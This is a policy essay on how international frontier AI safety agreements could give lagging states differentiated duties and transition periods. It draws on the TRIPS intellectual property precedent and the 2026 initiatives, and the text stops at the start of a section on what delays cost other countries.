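# Differentiated obligations and transition periods in international AI safety agreements

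## What AI safety agreements ask of states, and why some want more time

An international AI safety agreement is a set of promises between governments about who may build frontier AI systems, who has to test them, and whom a government must tell when one goes wrong. Frontier AI covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training and running them. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, do that work, but the possible damage reaches much further. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named three dangers in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026: autonomous systems that escape control, rogue actors who use AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic upheaval.

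Most of the states that a worldwide agreement would need are lagging states, meaning that they are well behind the leaders in frontier AI capability, regulatory capacity, or both. Regulatory capacity is the laws, staff, money and technical access that a state needs to carry out a duty, and it does not always match the state's ability to build AI. Norway, for example, has experienced regulators but no frontier AI company. A government that has just let foreign investors build a large data centre may employ nobody able to inspect it.

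Negotiators could give all these states the same duties as the United States and China, from the same date, or they could write differentiated obligations, which are treaty duties whose content or timing differs between groups of parties. One common form is the transition period, during which a party that has joined does not yet have to apply a given duty. It is unclear whether such terms would get lagging states to join without creating places where unsafe development can continue, and governments have hardly discussed the question so far.

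### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding worldwide treaty on frontier AI safety exists. The closest equivalent is a convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, drew up. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories by mid-June 2026. It also announced that the European Union ratified the convention on 15 May. The convention covers how the use of AI affects people's rights, so a state could comply fully while a company on its territory trained a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

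Frontier AI itself is the subject of declarations, proposals and talks, nearly all from the second half of 2026. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an initiative led by Finland and Norway. Leaders and ministers from 20 states signed it, as did the President of the European Commission. The Call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and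 convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Call does not use the word "binding" and commits its signatories only to exploring the institution, although Garekar describes it as a demand for binding international oversight.

Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside Germany, Canada and Australia. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did any least developed country (LDC), a state on the United Nations list defined by low income, weak human resources and economic vulnerability. The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This promise concerns benefits and expertise, and the signatories do not discuss whether poorer states should have lighter duties or later deadlines.

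Five days later, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and that it was too late to call for a halt. In a framework convention, states agree first on principles and institutions and leave most of the detailed duties to later negotiation. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992, which assigned different duties to different groups of states from the start. In Garekar's report of the speech, Balakrishnan did not propose such groups, but he said a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money. He cited the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as models for the institution he had in mind.

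On 9 November, a smaller group of nine states and nine companies signed a more detailed text in Paris, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of testing methods and results, and systems for reporting incidents and giving early warning. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

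The signatories make every actor in the AI ecosystem responsible "based on their role in this ecosystem", regardless of national income. Sierra Leone, a least developed country, makes the same promises as Japan because both sign as policy makers, and the heavier promises fall on whoever develops frontier models. Obligations therefore already differ by activity instead of wealth. This is attractive to lagging states because a state with no frontier developer has few developers' promises to oversee. However, the signatories also expect compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. A state that has no such authority must create one or find a way to rely on someone else's.

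Britain wants to take the matter to the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, which is practical help that lagging states lack. The G20 is a less promising forum for them, since most poor states have no seat of their own and African ones depend largely on the African Union's.

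China has set up its own organisation. Twenty-nine states, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). CCTV News's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists Togo, Sudan and Tanzania, all LDCs, among the states that signed at the end of that month. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, a foreign ministry spokesman said at a briefing, according to 曹 and 孙's Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The spokesman said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the global South.

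Magliveras (2026), written by a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, is the most useful guide to the agreement itself. The agreement's purposes include bridging the "AI divide" through wider access to the technology and dealing collectively with AI's risks. Its functions, which are limited to civilian AI, include building capacity and aligning governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras writes that members take on no specific duty to test, license or report anything, though he raises the possibility that the organisation could one day produce binding rules. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

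WAICO's financial clause contains the only graded duty between states in any of these initiatives. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that follows their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council, WAICO's governing body, may also take into account a member's level of development and capacity to pay. International organisations routinely grade their dues, but extending this to safety duties would be a much larger step.

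Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement. Their governments evidently see no need to choose between a group that talks mainly about control and one that talks mainly about access. But the signatures are limited evidence of their positions, because neither text yet requires them to regulate anyone.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have meanwhile been holding their own talks. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said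 afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Other countries have no part in these talks but are somewhat affected by the rivalry. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips that they had been able to rent in overseas data centres.

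### The duties a binding agreement might contain

A binding text could plausibly include six kinds of duty. Two of them, testing and incident reports, already appear in the Call and the Paris Declaration, and the Call's "verification" could well come to mean a third, inspection. The other three, licensing, chip records and limits on training, would go beyond both documents.

| Duty | What the state would have to do | What it needs in order to do it |
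|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Forbid or cap training above a set amount of computing power | A law with penalties; knowledge of every data centre on its territory large enough to matter |
| Licensing | Decide who may train or release a covered model, and on what conditions | An authority that can refuse; staff who can judge a developer's safety evidence; a route of appeal |
| Testing | Make sure that qualified evaluators examine a model for dangerous abilities before release | Evaluators, computing power and secure access to the model, or the right to rely on another state's results |
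| Incident reports | Collect reports of serious failures and pass them to other parties | A reporting law; a contact point; a shared way of classifying incidents; protection for whistleblowers |
| Chip records | Keep track of where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and who rents them | Customs data; reports from data centre operators; auditors to check them |
| Inspection | Admit inspectors to data centres and developers' premises, and act on what they find | A legal right of entry; rules to protect commercial and military secrets; trained inspectors, its own or foreign |

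The first row needs a measure, usually the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The parties' choice of measure determines which activities the agreement regulates, known as covered activities.

How hard each duty is to meet depends heavily on whether the activity takes place in the country. A state without a large data centre can pass a law against unlicensed frontier training and do little more than watch for new construction and unusual chip imports. The same law demands much more of a state that rents out computing power to foreign customers, because somebody has to find out what those customers are running. Testing is difficult everywhere, but it is also the duty for which states can most easily get outside help. Several of the year's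 proposals amount to offers of such help: the British institute's expertise, the Call's "trusted evaluation" for every region, and the hope in Paris that an existing network of measurement and evaluation bodies will make its methods accessible to more countries. Foreign inspectors can also do the technical work of inspection, but only the host government can let them in.

### Why some states would want more time

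None of the 2026 texts contains a transition period, because none contains a binding safety duty that could be postponed. The demand for a transition period has to be inferred from what lagging states lack and what they and their advocates already ask for.

Some states want more time partly because they lack computing power and trained staff. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) cites the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill as saying that researchers and developers across all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs. A government in that position has had little opportunity to train people who could evaluate a frontier model, and it would have to compete with the companies that build such models to hire them. Drafting a law, finding a budget and hiring staff take years even where nobody objects.

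Many governments have also had little say in the existing rules. Mills cites a 2024 report by a UN advisory body which found that 118 countries, overwhelmingly in the global South, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, partly addressed this by bringing together 170 countries. Two of its co-leads, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, discuss the result in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*. They want a common safety baseline from which each nation could work out what to build first, and a trust fund, like the one behind the UN's climate science panel, to help governments with less money attend. A state that needs help to send a delegation will probably also need time to carry out any resulting agreement.

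The third motive is economic and harder to satisfy. A government may fear that safety rules will make today's ranking permanent, leaving a few countries with powerful AI and a treaty that forbids the rest to catch up. In a separate conversation that Garekar reports, Balakrishnan explained China's determination by saying that it missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and does not intend to miss out again. Other latecomers could reason the same way.

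Whether these motives justify more time depends largely on which duties would be delayed. A state that lacks evaluators has a good case for more time to set up testing, preferably with help. But a state that wants room to catch up is asking for freedom to train large models, which safety agreements exist to control.

### The TRIPS precedent and the central difficulty

Treaty drafters faced a similar problem with TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, which has bound members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to minimum standards for patents, copyright, trademarks and similar rights since 1995. When governments concluded it in 1994, many poorer countries had weak patent laws or gave medicines no patents at all. Rich members had one year to comply. Developing countries had five, plus another five for patents on kinds of product they had not protected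 before, and LDCs had until 2006. WTO members have since extended the LDC deadline three times, most recently to July 2034. Lawyers use the term TRIPS flexibilities for these delays and for the exceptions and options the agreement allows. One such option is the compulsory licence, by which a government lets someone make a patented product without the owner's consent. The thirty years since TRIPS took effect show how states bargained over extra time, what they did with it, and how hard it was to end.

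The comparison with TRIPS has limits. Delaying a patent law mainly hurt foreign patent holders and often helped the country's own patients by giving them cheaper medicines, but delaying an AI safety law may put people anywhere at risk. The TRIPS delays also ran for years and then decades, while the leading AI companies release new models every few months.

Strict, uniform duties may keep lagging states out of an agreement, either because they cannot comply or because they see no benefit in joining, and states that stay out are not bound by it. Lighter or later duties may bring those states in but leave dangerous work on their territory unregulated for as long as the concession lasts. Either approach could create a haven, meaning a jurisdiction where covered activity takes place because the rules are weaker, delayed or not enforced. For example, a company that could not get a licence at home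 might rent a data centre in a country whose licensing duty begins in five years, train its model there, and use the finished model anywhere.

It is uncertain how likely companies are to move frontier training to exempt countries. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a country with a few hundred could not host one today, even if its laws allowed it. But companies can move chips, money and engineers much faster than treaty obligations phase in, and a long, guaranteed exemption would give them a reason to do so.

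## Making an offer that lagging states will accept and can rely on

### Whether lagging states are worth a concession

A drafter could object that lagging states have little to offer. Companies develop frontier models in only two jurisdictions, the United States and China, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses a figure of about seven months for the gap between those two, and everyone else is further behind. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits and enforced them at home, the agreement would cover nearly all of today's frontier training. Each additional party would bring its own demands and exceptions, and would only be promising not to do something it already cannot do.

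A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, partly follows this reasoning. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the United States and China in charge of an executive council and require only a small number of parties to consent to changes. But they also insist that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer did. If these rough estimates are close, lagging states would go from hardly mattering in the first year of an agreement to mattering a great deal by the third, which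 is soon by the standards of treaty-making.

The number of states an agreement needs also depends on what it restricts. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Universities in a great many countries could afford such a cluster, so nearly every government would have to look for clusters of this size. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would need far fewer governments, mainly those with very large data centres on their territory.

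*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that states such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. A company can rent computing power far from its headquarters, and governments in the global South have land to offer and strong reasons to use tax breaks to compete for data centres. Amazon and Microsoft each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India over ten years. Engineers in these countries can also fine-tune powerful models that others have published, training them further for new and possibly dangerous purposes. A government that comes to see advanced AI as essential to its development might also relax its rules to attract AI companies.

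Some of this evidence is out of date. Abungu and colleagues treated a 10-megawatt data centre as large enough for the leading training runs, but the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier run now need several times as much power. They also acknowledged that OpenAI appeared to have trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the American Midwest, and they could only predict that companies would later train farther away. That prediction looks better now, because the US government moved in November 2026 against chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which suggests that those chips are used for serious work.

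The most persuasive reason to want more states to sign is the risk that those outside the agreement become havens for bad actors. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that this may be the strongest argument for a global regime, since bad actors in AI, as in terrorism and cybersecurity, can shift or mask their location.

Legitimacy is harder to assess. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from Africa, Asia and Latin America in the main AI initiatives, and Abungu and colleagues warn that states which have to fight for a voice will distrust the outcome. They cite the 2001 Doha Declaration. African governments, struggling to pay for HIV drugs, asked the WTO for a special discussion of patents and medicines, and its members then confirmed that governments could use the flexibilities in the TRIPS agreement to protect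 public health. Countries with little pharmaceutical research had influenced how WTO members interpreted the rules on drug patents. A similar coalition could strengthen an AI agreement, but it could also loosen the safety rules if its members thought those rules were keeping them poor.

A safety agreement needs the participation of states that have large data centres or a realistic prospect of them, so it is worth offering them a good deal. The reasons to include a poor state with hardly any chips are legitimacy and the chance that its situation will change, which justify a more modest offer, such as more time and some help.

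### How TRIPS was agreed

When the United States and its allies proposed to include intellectual property in the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that began in 1986, India and Brazil led the opposition. Neither country granted patents on medicines themselves, and both had local manufacturers who copied foreign drugs. According to Hold and Mercurio (2013), in *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs*, the developing countries first argued that the subject belonged to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency already responsible for it, and then fell back on arguing that a trade agreement should cover only counterfeit goods. The United States, the European Communities, Japan and Switzerland insisted on and obtained minimum standards for nearly every kind of intellectual property.

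Industry wanted intellectual property rules in a trade agreement because trade agreements have penalties. Under the older WIPO conventions, a government could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, which did little to deter anyone. In the WTO, a country that broke its patent commitments could lose export sales. Abbott (2025), in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*, writes that this was one of the WTO's main attractions for companies, since many developing countries depended on exports of farm goods and commodities.

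Rich countries also used those exports as an inducement to join, by offering better access to their markets for farm goods and clothing. They had protected their farmers heavily and had limited clothing imports by quota for decades. Governments considering staying out also worried, according to Hold and Mercurio, that they would miss out on future foreign investment and technology.

The threats came mainly from the United States. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair, even when the other country has broken no international agreement. The United States opened cases against Brazil, Argentina, India, China and Taiwan, among others, and in 1988 it put tariffs of 100 per cent on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines. In the same year Congress added Special 301, an annual review of how well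 other countries protect intellectual property, with watch lists for those that fall short. India lost its tariff preferences on pharmaceutical products in 1992, a year after it was listed. Hold and Mercurio think that the threats weakened the resistance of Brazil and South Korea in particular and, perhaps more importantly, kept the opponents from forming an effective coalition. Many governments then began to see TRIPS as protection, because they hoped that a multilateral agreement with its own dispute panels would end unilateral threats.

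WTO members also had to accept all the main agreements together, a rule that trade lawyers call the single undertaking. A country could not accept the textile deal and refuse TRIPS. It could not keep its old trade terms by staying out either, because the United States and the European Communities left the previous agreement, the GATT of 1947, after joining the WTO, which ended their obligations under it to countries that had not joined.

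By 1990 the opponents of TRIPS had stopped trying to block the text and were trying to shape it. *Presentation on Articles 7 and 8 of TRIPS*, an account by Sangeeta S. from the Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy group, describes resistance to new standards as having "proved futile". Fourteen developing countries submitted their own draft, which became the basis for the articles on the agreement's objectives and principles. Bangladesh, speaking for the least developed countries (LDCs), asked for freedom to pursue development policies and for access to technology. The LDCs received a long transition period, and rich members agreed to give their own companies incentives to transfer technology to them.

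The delays made the whole package much easier to sign. Hold and Mercurio observe that governments did not have to apply TRIPS immediately and so faced no immediate economic cost. A trade minister could bring home promises of better market access in 1994 and leave the new patent law to a successor.

The promised benefits took longer to arrive. Importing countries kept about half of their textile trade under quota until the last day of the ten-year phase-out, at the end of 2004, whereas developing countries had to meet most of their TRIPS duties from January 2000. Sangeeta S. reports continuing concern that the promise of technology transfer "has not been delivered". The transition period was the only part of the bargain that developing countries received on time, probably because rich members only had to wait.

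No one can say what the delays would have achieved alone, because the same governments were also facing offers and threats, and they could not refuse TRIPS without losing the rest of the WTO. TRIPS is therefore good evidence that transition periods can make a demanding agreement acceptable, though it is poor evidence that they can persuade a state that is free to refuse.

### How far the concession held

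TRIPS lets members exceed its minimum standards and does not forbid them from pressing other members to do so. In Abbott's account, rich countries regarded TRIPS as a good beginning and went on seeking better terms in bilateral and regional deals. These terms, which lawyers call TRIPS-plus, typically include longer patents, exclusive rights over the trial data that drug companies submit to regulators, and narrower grounds for compulsory licences. TRIPS also made such deals unusually valuable because, with few exceptions, a member that grants an intellectual property advantage to one country's nationals must extend it to those of every other WTO member. One successful American negotiation therefore also benefits Swiss and Japanese patent holders.

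Many hoped that TRIPS would end unilateral pressure, but it mostly did not. In 1994 Congress wrote into US law that a country could comply with TRIPS and still fail to protect intellectual property adequately, and the United States kept publishing its annual watch lists. The European Communities challenged Section 301 at the WTO. In 1999 a panel let the law stand because the US government had committed not to declare a breach of WTO rules before WTO proceedings were over. The US could still list a country that had broken no WTO rule.

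New WTO members had to negotiate their terms individually. Cambodia, a least developed country that joined in 2004, promised to apply TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, by 2007, although existing least developed members could delay patent protection for medicines until 2016. A senior WTO official said that Cambodia could still use the longer delay for medicines, but its written commitments gave the earlier date.

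Some states gave up their transition periods without facing any sanction. The members of OAPI, an intellectual property organisation of mostly French-speaking African states, share one patent law, so a single member could not easily keep its own delay. They revised that law to meet TRIPS standards with effect from 2002, four years before the deadline for least developed countries, even though most of them were in that group. *The role of intellectual property rights on access to medicines* (Motari, Nikiema and colleagues, 2021) analysed patent data from OAPI and its mainly English-speaking counterpart, ARIPO, and concluded that the worries of the 1990s about high medicine prices and late generics were still relevant.

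South Africa met the fiercest resistance. In 1997, with HIV spreading rapidly, its parliament passed a law that allowed the government to import patented medicines from wherever they were cheapest and encouraged pharmacists to use generics. About forty drug companies sued in 1998, and the United States put the country on a Special 301 watch list. After an international outcry, President Clinton ordered the US government in May 2000 not to seek changes to sub-Saharan African laws that widened access to HIV medicines, provided that the laws complied with TRIPS. The companies dropped their case in April 2001. South Africa had needed three years and a worldwide campaign to defend its use of options that TRIPS gives every member.

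This history led many people to think the flexibilities existed only on paper. 't Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues (2018), in *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities*, checked this against the letters, licences and notifications that governments and procurement agencies produced between 2001 and 2016. They found 176 instances in 89 countries in which a government used a flexibility or similar measure to get cheaper medicines, announced that it would, or received a request to do so. These included 100 compulsory licences and 40 uses of the special LDC delay for medicines. Governments carried out 152 of the 176, mostly through routine, unpublicised purchasing. More than three quarters of the instances concerned HIV and related diseases. In 26 cases the government told its supplier that no relevant patent existed in the country, which was true in only four.

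Larger and more visible users faced most of the pressure. 't Hoen and colleagues recount that compulsory licences in Brazil, India and Thailand provoked harsh responses from the United States and the European Union. When Colombia considered one for the cancer drug imatinib in 2016, US officials threatened to withdraw support for its peace process. All four are middle-income countries with drug markets worth defending. Poor countries that quietly bought generic HIV drugs with donors' money cost the patent holders little and generally faced less pressure. This pattern is discouraging for AI because it implies that powerful states will respect a concession where little is at stake and press hardest on the states that host the most chips.

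Other flexibilities failed because they were too complicated. A compulsory licence normally has to supply mainly the domestic market, which does not help a country without drug factories. WTO members therefore created a special licence for export in 2003 and later made it a permanent part of TRIPS. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, found five attempts to use it by the end of 2024. Only one succeeded, a shipment of HIV drugs from Canada to Rwanda that took nearly four years. The other four also involved Canada. They stalled largely because Canadian law allowed such licences only for products on an official list, and the government either did not add the drug in time or did not respond.

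A more comfortable explanation for low use is that countries often did not need the flexibilities. Companies began to license HIV drugs voluntarily, and from 2010 the Medicines Patent Pool negotiated such licences, which covered most people with HIV in developing countries. By 2016, 't Hoen and colleagues report, 93 per cent of people on HIV treatment were taking generics. The possibility of a compulsory licence also had effects. Dunn and colleagues count 49 proposed licences that governments did not carry out, and in 23 of these the patent holder had offered a discount, a donation or a voluntary licence. LDCs do not have to notify anyone when they use their delay for medicines, so the absence of recorded uses since 2009 is weak evidence that they have not used it.

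This explanation works well for HIV and much less well for other diseases. According to Correa (2018), in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir could cost as much as $84,000 per patient where it was patented, while its expected price without a patent was below $300. Governments also now carry through a smaller share of the licences they consider, which Dunn and colleagues put at 70 per cent for 2001 to 2016 and 33 per cent for 2017 to 2024. Excluding pending cases raises the later figure to 44 per cent, and part of the remaining fall comes from the growing number of cases in rich countries, which drop them more often. Fear of retaliation may account for some of the rest, but no database can count the licences that officials were too afraid to propose.

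The TRIPS concession appears to have held fairly well for the poorest countries in one well-funded field, but to have been much less dependable elsewhere. A state deciding whether to trust a similar promise on AI would have good reason to ask what stops the other parties from taking it back.

### What the offer and the threat would be in AI

Lagging states have been fairly clear about what they want. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Narendra Modi described the global South as lacking "compute power, talent, data, or the financial resources" (Uribe Terán, 2025, *The AI Race*). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) proposes that frontier states could make access to AI's benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. It compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology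 while trying to prevent its military use. The possible benefits are of three kinds: the resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, and a share of the money from AI.

Access to finished models is the easiest benefit to offer and perhaps the least persuasive, because companies already sell it almost everywhere. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT. A treaty could still offer lower prices, early access or a guarantee against being cut off. The guarantee might become the most valuable as hospitals and tax offices come to depend on a foreign model.

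Many governments want computing power more than anything else on offer, but it is also the riskiest thing to give them. A state that receives tens of thousands of advanced chips in return for signing could then host frontier training. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing AI technology narrows the gap so much that a lagging state joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing nuclear technology carried a similar risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

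The obvious compromise is to offer computing time in monitored data centres and keep the chips themselves under supervision. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar, with access to AI infrastructure "for allowed use". But whoever runs the data centre can cut a government off at any moment, with or without good reason. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, fear this kind of dependence on the United States or China. Their objection is hard to answer, because the control that makes the computing time safe to offer also makes it unreliable for the recipient. They also argue that earlier promises to share benefits, such as those from genetic resources and outer space, rarely shifted power towards poorer countries.

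Help with testing avoids most of this conflict. A visiting evaluation team or a secure connection to a foreign laboratory is of little use for building a dangerous model, and other parties benefit when a government can check what companies do on its territory. But such help is a modest inducement, since it makes a duty easier to carry out and does little for a country's growth. Money is more attractive than help with testing and carries fewer security risks than chips. Dennis and colleagues discuss payments out of AI companies' profits or the tax revenue on them, but a state that depends on such payments also depends on the politics of the country that makes them.

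Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could renege on promised benefits after other states had planned around them, leaving those states worse off than before. The TRIPS bargain had this weakness, since rich members were slow to open their textile markets and made only vague commitments on technology transfer. An AI agreement could do better by specifying quantities and dates, such as a set number of chip-hours each year from the year of signature, and by starting the benefits before the burdensome duties.

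In an AI agreement, export controls on chips would play the role of Section 301. Scher and colleagues list them with sanctions and visa bans as ways to deal with reluctant states. The threat would be strongest against states that want to host large data centres, where it is most needed, because they have to import nearly everything inside them. A state that has few chips and expects no more has little to lose. The equivalent of the single undertaking would be a rule that states can have the computing power only if they accept the inspections that go with it.

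The strength of an offer depends largely on whether the United States and China act together. In the 1980s Brazil and Korea had no substitute for the American market. Today a government threatened by either power can turn to the other for chips and models, and several governments have joined initiatives on both sides. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by both powers to attract nearly all other states, which is plausible because those states would have nobody else to turn to. If only one power leads, its threats are much weaker and it has to offer larger inducements to compensate.

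States that are pressured into signing an agreement can also end up complying with it. Abbott concludes that TRIPS members applied its rules, not always as rich countries would have preferred, "but well enough". That standard is less reassuring when a government has to notice a single dangerous training run.

### A promise not to demand more

If lagging states are to rely on a delay, the agreement needs a clause forbidding parties to use tariffs, export licences, aid or access to AI to make another party apply a duty before its date or accept a stricter duty. TRIPS has no such clause, and powerful countries used bilateral deals and the terms on which new members joined to get more than it required, so the new clause would cover both. States that share a regional law would need explicit permission to keep their own dates within it. Any party could still move faster.

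Such a clause is unusual, though it has precedents. WTO members must go through the organisation's procedures to establish that another member has broken the rules before they retaliate. Clinton's order of 2000 went further for HIV/AIDS drugs in sub-Saharan Africa. It barred the American government from seeking changes to a country's law, even "through negotiation", as long as the law met the TRIPS minimum. But the order bound only American officials, and a later president could withdraw it.

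Recent trade practice has moved away from offers that states can rely on. Abbott describes an agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025, which obliges Malaysia to protect intellectual property robustly. Nothing in the agreement prevents either side from imposing additional tariffs for reasons such as economic or national security, and either side can end it with 180 days' notice. Malaysia therefore accepted obligations without any assurance against further demands. If the United States insisted on similar terms in an AI agreement, it could cut a transition period short whenever it chose.

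Even a well-written clause would be difficult to enforce. Abbott judges that the WTO no longer has a functioning dispute system. When members challenged the American steel and aluminium tariffs, the United States invoked national security rather than deny breaking its commitments. The panel rejected that argument in 2022. Trade law usually lets the injured country suspend its own obligations towards the offender. In an AI agreement this would be dangerous, because the suspended obligations might be the ones that keep everybody safe. It would be better to let the injured state claim extra benefits, such as more computing time or money from a fund that the offender has already paid into.

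Companies can also apply pressure. The plaintiffs in South Africa were drug manufacturers, and a clause that binds only governments would not have stopped them. In AI, companies and their home governments may also push for weaker rules instead of stricter ones. At the same Paris summit, as Uribe Terán recounts, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A government that shares this view, or a company choosing where to build, could urge a lagging state to use its full delay. A clause on outside pressure should therefore also forbid parties to reward a state for postponing its safety duties.

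The main drawback of the clause is that it would protect a state that is turning into a haven for unlicensed training. Suppose a country has five years before it must license frontier training, and in the second year a foreign company fills a new data centre there with 50,000 advanced chips. Other parties would want to threaten the government with tariffs or the loss of further chips unless it introduced licensing at once. The clause would forbid such threats, and could therefore shield the kind of training run that the agreement exists to prevent.

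The drafter can limit this drawback by tying the protection to a measurable condition. Parties would promise not to press a state for early compliance as long as the computing capacity on its territory stayed below a stated amount and nobody trained a covered model there. Inspectors must be able to verify the condition, because an exception for whatever a party considers a threat to its security would soon override the promise in practice, as security exceptions have done in trade agreements.

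This version gives dependable protection to states with few chips, which other parties have the least reason to press. A government that hopes to host large data centres would see that it will lose this protection just when the protection becomes valuable. The promise alone will not persuade such states to join, so they will also need benefits that start early and are difficult to take away.

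## Sorting the duties into those that can wait and those that cannot

A transition period can postpone some of an agreement's duties while others apply from the start, as in TRIPS.

### How TRIPS sorted its rules

Articles 65 and 66 of the TRIPS Agreement, reproduced on the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement* page, set the timing. No member had to apply any of the rules during the first year. After that, the starting date varied by rule and by the member's group.

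| Rule | Rich members | Developing countries | LDCs, original date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination (Articles 3, 4 and 5) | 1996 | 1996 | 1996 |
| Most other rules | 1996 | 2000 | 2006 |
| Product patents in newly covered fields | 1996 | 2005 | 2006 |

Countries moving from central planning to a market economy could also wait until 2000 if they were reforming their intellectual property systems and had special problems in doing so.

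No member could postpone the non-discrimination rules in TRIPS beyond 1996. Article 3 obliges a member to treat other members' nationals at least as well as its own, and Article 4 bars it from favouring one foreign country's nationals over another's. Article 5 exempts certain procedures under WIPO treaties from both rules. Applying the rules cost almost nothing because it required no patent office or examiners. A government that granted no patents on medicines could comply by refusing them to everyone. The rules also prevented a member from using its delay to protect its own companies' inventions while those companies freely copied foreign ones.

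Product patents in new fields, especially medicines, were the most expensive part of TRIPS for many poorer countries because they would end local copying and raise prices. Article 65.4 gave a country the extra years only for fields in which its law did not yet allow such patents when its general delay ended. A country that already patented medicines got no extra time for them, so the longest delay went to the countries with the most to change.

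This sorting depended mostly on how much compliance would cost the complying state. That was reasonable for TRIPS because a delay did limited harm to everyone else.

### What a delay costs other countries

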